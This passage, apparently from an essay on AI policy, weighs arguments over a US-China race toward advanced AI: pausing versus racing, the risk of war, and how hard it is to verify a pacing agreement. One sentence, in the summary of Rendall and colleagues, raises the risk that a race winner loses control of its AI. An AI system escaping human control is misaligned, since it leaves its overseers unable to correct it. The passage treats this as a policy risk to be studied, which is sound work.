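A domestic slowdown may also help foreign competitors, who would not have to follow it. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably can't do it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have US companies resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

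Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether racing would make the United States safer. The United States might lose the race. Fear of falling behind could also lead to war, especially if either side thought AI was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. And the winner might lose control of its AI. They argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win could provoke it to compete.

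Their argument depends partly on a judgement about China's intentions, which could be wrong or change. As in *Racing to Ruin*, the smaller the two governments think the danger is, the more they need to trust each other. If both believed it was extreme, even a modest chance that the other was willing to stop might be enough for each to stop.

The pacing equilibrium would be especially hard for a government to accept. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the leader has to let its rival catch up before the two can pace together, so a US president would have to give up the lead deliberately and rely on being able to see whether China then tried to pull ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, which would make this difficult to check.
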